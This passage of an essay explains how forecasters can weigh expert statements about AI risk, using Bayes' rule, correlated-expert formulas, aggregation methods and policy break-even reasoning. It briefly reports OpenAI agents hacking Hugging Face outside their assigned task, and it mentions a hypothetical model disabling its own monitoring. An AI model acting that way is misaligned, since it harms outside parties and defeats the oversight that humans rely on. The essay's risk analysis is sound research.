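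| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Experts probably do understand AI better to some extent, but part of their advantage could come from a general habit of expecting technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that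 year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they asked about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

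Accuracy had no clear link with estimates of existential risk, since the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The four AI outcomes in the table also depend largely on one development, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. Data this limited could easily fail to show a real link between predicting AI progress and judging AI risk well.

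The superforecasters' errors on AI still matter to anyone who relies on their low estimates of extinction risk. The Olympiad result is evidence that they underestimated progress, which is a reason to raise any estimate that is low because the forecaster expected slow progress. But it hardly affects the estimates of those who expect people to keep control of even very capable systems.

### Election misinformation

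Broad samples of AI researchers ranked false information as their top concern about AI in both 2023 and 2024. National elections in more than 60 countries in 2024 soon tested part of this concern.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. For the other 39, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI and concluded that it would usually have been cheap. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

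Both counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed, and AI-written text is much harder to spot than fake video. Neither measures whether the fakes changed anyone's vote. Meta also had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Still, enough deepfakes to overwhelm an election would have been hard to miss, and there is no good evidence that this happened in 2024.

This doesn't strictly refute the researchers, who rated how much concern a scenario deserved over thirty years and gave no probability for 2024. But it suggests that they judged AI's ability to produce propaganda better than its effect on elections. They were right that AI would make propaganda cheap and convincing. Whether it changes a result depends on voters, who are hard to persuade and already had plenty of falsehoods to choose from before AI.

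AI could still influence elections through conversations with voters. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that talking to a chatbot shifted people's views of candidates more than political advertisements typically do. Participants in the experiment had agreed to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign would first have to get voters to do so. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

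### Cyberattacks

Experts' concern about cyberattacks has held up better. In late 2025, the specialists whom Saeri and colleagues questioned chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern more often than any other risk. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

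The 2026 attack only partly fits the specialists' category. They were rating attacks that people carry out deliberately with AI, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their assigned task. An expert who had ranked misalignment first could also cite the incident as support. The specialists were right that AI would soon be involved in serious intrusions, but many of them would have listed the most prominent one of the following year under a different category.

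Financial losses are harder to attribute to AI. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI may have contributed, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but reported losses had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022, from $3.5 billion, before criminals had such tools. The FBI's total also covers every kind of online fraud and depends on how many victims come forward.

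The expert panel's forecasts should soon allow a more exact check. Its median expert predicted losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept growing at their average rate since 2022, about 27% a year, they would reach roughly $27 billion in 2026. A total near that figure would be compatible with either scenario, and with AI having no effect. The two forecasts for 2031 are further apart, at $46 billion and $70 billion, so losses that year will be more informative.

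### From capability to harm

Forecasting harm from AI usually involves forecasting what AI will be able to do, but it also requires judging how people will use those capabilities and how well others will defend against them. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked biosecurity experts about capability and harm separately. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but it did in early 2025.

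By the experts' own reasoning, the higher estimate of 1.5% a year already applied when the survey came out. Correcting this timing error takes no knowledge of virology, but the error doesn't show whether 1.5% was a good estimate. Several years without such an epidemic wouldn't show much either, since even at 1.5% a year the chance of five years without one is about 93%.

A good record of predicting capabilities therefore deserves some weight when a harm follows closely from the capability. Someone who correctly foresaw that AI would find software flaws had a good reason to expect more break-ins. Such a record deserves much less weight when the harm depends on what voters, employers or governments do, as the experience with election deepfakes suggests. A record of accurate dates is relevant to how soon loss of control could become a danger, but it is little help in judging whether people could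 correct a very capable system, which LeCun and Russell disagree about.

Some forecasts of harm can eventually be scored. In mid-2026 the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The superforecasters' answers imply about 18%, which is too close to the experts' figure for the outcome in 2031 to show which group judges harm better.

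## How to use expert statements in a forecast

Most forecasts of serious harm from AI can't be checked for years. Until then, a forecaster has to decide how much a survey result, a signature or a resignation post should move their estimate.

### Weighing a single statement

A warning is evidence of high risk only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when the risk is high than when it is low. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form:

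odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the risk is high / chance of the statement if the risk is low)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has either a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 ("high risk") or a 0.1% chance ("low risk"), and she gives high risk a probability of 20%. Then three people warn her that AI is very dangerous. One is a campaigner who has said so for 15 years and would sound the alarm either way. Another is an engineer at an AI company who will lose money and friends by speaking out. The last is the engineer's colleague, who repeats the engineer's warning. With invented numbers:

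| Speaker | Chance of warning if risk is high | Chance of warning if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Engineer | 20% | 4% | 5 | 57% |
| Colleague, once the engineer has spoken | 80% | 80% | 1 | 57% |

Nearly all of the change comes from the engineer. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from about 2% to 5.7% (57% × 10% + 43% × 0.1%). If she had mistaken the colleague for a second, independent engineer, she would have put the probability of high risk at 87% and of catastrophe at almost 9%.

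Silence is also evidence, though usually weaker. If the engineer had said nothing, the likelihood ratio would have been 80/96, and her estimate would have fallen only from 20% to 17%. The campaigner's silence would be stronger evidence. Its probability is 5% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low, so it would halve the odds and lower her estimate to 11%.

The engineer's ratio of 5 is probably too generous for a question as hard as extinction. Giving something up to speak suggests that the engineer is sincere, but the engineer can still be wrong. Suppose engineers come to believe that the risk is high 60% of the time when it is and 40% of the time when it isn't, and that only believers speak out. If believers are equally willing to speak in both cases, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, no matter how much the engineer gives up. The forecaster would then end at 28% instead of 57%. So the warnings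 by AI company staff in September 2026 are much better evidence that some insiders are afraid than that they are right.

When an engineer reports an event rather than an opinion, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, the forecaster can ask how likely that event would be if the risk were high and if it were low. The engineer's own view of the risk then hardly matters.

### How many opinions a crowd contains

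In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proves that someone like the engineer's colleague adds nothing. The likelihood ratio for two people who agree is the first person's ratio multiplied by a second fraction:

chance that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true / chance that the second agrees with the first if the claim is false

This fraction is 1 for a follower who would agree whether or not the claim is true. It is still 1 if the follower copies the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A second expert adds evidence only if they might have caught the first one's mistake, for instance because they ran their own experiment or looked for objections before agreeing.

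In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle doesn't hold in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an unjustified assumption. One possible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow. If the colleague repeats only people whose earlier warnings proved right, the repetition is evidence that the engineer is reliable, which is useful to a forecaster who didn't already know that.

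Most experts are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of partly dependent ones is worth. Suppose n experts each give an estimate, all equally accurate on average, and r is the average correlation between their opinions. If v is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the group's average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. A group of m independent experts would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives

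effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 signatories of a joint statement and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, however large the group. A second thousand signatories with the same correlation would raise it from 9.91 to 9.96. A single equally accurate expert whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would add a whole opinion, provided the forecaster weighed that expert separately from the group.

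Nobody knows the right value of r for AI risk. Experts in other fields often agree closely because they have similar training and see the same information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) found that a central influence is how strongly the pieces of information are correlated with each other. It also lists correlations that earlier studies had measured: 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff who forecast advertising sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At 0.6 or above, even 1,000 experts would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

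Those correlations probably make experts look more redundant than they are. Good doctors agree partly because they are right about which patients are sickest, and the formula should count only the errors they share. Measuring shared errors takes many questions with known answers, which we don't have for AI catastrophe. But AI researchers read the same arguments and try the same models, so an r of 0.1 seems low. INSEAD Knowledge gives an example in which ten similar experts provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which corresponds to an r of about 0.26 to 0.44.

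Even this correction gives a joint statement too much weight, because the signatories didn't give estimates. The forecaster needs to know how much harder it would have been to find 1,000 signatories if the risk were low. In a field with tens of thousands of researchers and engineers, it might not have been much harder.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

A forecaster who isn't a specialist also has to decide whom to believe when experts contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use, and they differ a lot in how well they work for AI risk:

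- The experts' arguments. A layperson may be unable to judge the arguments themselves but can notice that one side answers every objection while the other ignores some. This is practical for AI risk, because experts such as Russell and LeCun have argued in public. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are.
- Agreement from other experts. The number of people on each side tells a layperson little until they know how independent those people are, and worried people are more likely to join the AI safety field in the first place.
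- Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and prizes. Hinton's and LeCun's shared Turing Award shows that their peers respect their work on neural networks. It can't help anyone choose between them, and no institution certifies people in forecasting loss of control.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Interests are fairly easy to find in AI too, but both sides have them.
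- Track records. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because some claims that only an expert can make today will be easy for everyone to check later. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which anybody on the street there will be able to confirm on the day.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked against what happens, and so can some forecasts of cyberattacks and other limited harms. Track records can therefore help a forecaster decide whom to believe about the timing of advanced AI. Experts' arguments are the best of the five kinds of evidence on whether people could correct a very capable system. A conflict of interest is a reason to give an expert's statement less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

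*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later philosophical paper, is more doubtful that a layperson's attempts to pick the right expert will reliably lead to a better justified judgment. A forecaster can accept much of this, because a forecast doesn't require choosing one expert over another. Someone who can't tell whether Russell or LeCun is right can give each view some probability.

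### Combining estimates

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 60%. Estimates of AI risk are often skewed like this, so the "average" depends heavily on how you calculate it.

The median is the middle estimate, 3%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 14.8%. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, p / (1 − p) for each probability p, converted back to a probability.

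(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0309 × 0.111 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.035, which is a probability of 3.4%

The methods react differently when one extreme expert becomes more extreme:

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 60% | 3% | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 3% | 14.8% | 0.9% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 3% | 20.8% | 4.8% |

If the lowest estimate in a group of experts falls from 0.1% to one in a million, the median stays the same and the mean barely changes, although an expert who says one in a million is claiming to know far more. The geometric mean of odds reflects that difference. Also, if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the geometric mean doubles too.

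*Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for using the mean of the probabilities instead of the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%, whereas the mean gives each event exactly a third. The mean is also the right answer when one expert is right and nobody knows which. A single careless source can also pull the geometric mean arbitrarily low, and one answer of 0% makes the combined estimate zero, whatever everyone else said.

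Commenters below the post replied that the median and the geometric mean of odds had consistently beaten the mean on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain. Someone else described a case with the same ten numbers in which the tenth person's estimate is the better one. Asked about the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. Any formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same result in both cases, so a forecaster has to know how the experts arrived at them.

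The median and range together are the safest description of what a group thinks about AI risk. The mean is a better basis for a decision if any of the experts could be the one who is right. The geometric mean of odds is risky because it gives tiny probabilities a lot of weight, as if they reflected strong knowledge, when some result from the format of the question, as they did in the survey of college graduates. None of the three methods corrects for experts who copy one another.

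### Whether extinction estimates should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of the probability of extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this one.

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent machine from similar past events, as car insurers do for accidents, because there are none. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different to give a number. Forecasters also can't calculate the probability from a theory, because nobody has a theory of technology and government comparable to the one astronomers have for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate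 how often larger ones should occur.

The remaining way to estimate extinction risk is personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

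They say past accuracy can't identify the best judge either. They imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and on those questions their expected Brier scores differ by at most 0.0001. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better.

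This is correct for a broad mix of questions, but a test made up only of rare events could detect forecasters who exaggerate small risks with far fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, probably none will happen. If the true chance were 1%, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, which seems to be their better argument.

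They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high number can signal commitment to AI safety. Some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, which encourages uncertain people to aim high. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That rule is defensible for lawmaking, but a forecaster who wants an accurate number also has to consider why estimates might be too low. For example, researchers are under pressure to sound sensible, which could lower their estimates.

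Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that governments owe the public an explanation when they impose costs, and that "experts guessed 5%" is a poor one. They advise policymakers to ignore surveys that only combine researchers' guesses. Instead, they recommend forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

Grace responds to this type of criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that policy already rests on guesses, because a government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is betting on the size of the benefits and harms. In her view, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. Even rough estimates also refute the claim that no expert is worried, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true.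 But she doesn't think governments should act on the exact numbers, and would rather the estimates prompted urgent, more careful analysis.

The two sides are closer than they look, since neither would write a law because a median was 5% rather than 2%. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they can't be confident about that either. The reader also asked why a policy should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

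Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments and companies will do, so a policymaker can't use it to work out how much a policy would reduce the risk. For example, the chance that an asteroid destroys humanity might be close to zero because people would deflect it, but cancelling the deflection programme would raise that chance.

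A break-even calculation avoids some of these difficulties. It starts with the policy and asks how high the risk would have to be for the policy to be worthwhile:

break-even risk = cost of the policy / (harm of the catastrophe × share of the risk that the policy removes)

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 points of harm and a new rule would remove a tenth of the risk. If the rule costs 5 points, it is worthwhile when the risk without it is above 5%. The median AI expert (12%) and the median superforecaster (2.13%) in the 2022 tournament should therefore disagree about this rule. A rule that costs 0.5 points breaks even at 0.5%, and both should accept it. One that costs 20 points breaks even at 20%, and both should reject it. (This treats their estimates as the risk without the rule.)

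Estimates this rough can therefore settle some decisions but not others. The calculation doesn't remove the problem of legitimacy, since people burdened by a rule can still ask where the numbers came from, but they can at least see which number the decision depends on.

### A procedure for forecasters

1. Record the exact question, the group or person, the date and the audience. The entry for Evan Hubinger's 2026 estimate would be: more than 10%; AI kills all humans; within a decade; head of alignment science at Anthropic; 8 September 2026; a public reply to a colleague's resignation. "Top safety researcher sees 10% risk" leaves out nearly everything a forecaster needs for a later comparison.

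2. Compare only like with like. If two entries differ only in their dates, the change may be a real update. If the group or the deadline differs as well, a forecaster should treat them as two separate pieces of evidence and not as a trend.

3. Give more weight to changes within a panel than to changes between separate samples, after checking how many people dropped out.

4. Ask for reasons, and for events that would change the expert's view. Narayanan and Kapoor provide a good example. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority if they agreed, but that the question defined parity too weakly, by performance on graduate exams. A forecaster who knows this can look for evidence about real work and then see whether they change their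 minds.

5. Before revising an estimate, group the statements by their source. Ten researchers who cite the same incident mostly provide one piece of evidence, and the forecaster should estimate a likelihood ratio for the incident, not for each researcher.

6. Use rankings to choose what to investigate. A high rank means that many informed people think a danger deserves attention, but it doesn't supply a probability. Disagreements between rankings can be especially useful. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed ranked overreliance on AI much higher by concern than by severity, so a forecaster could start by asking them what harm they had in mind.
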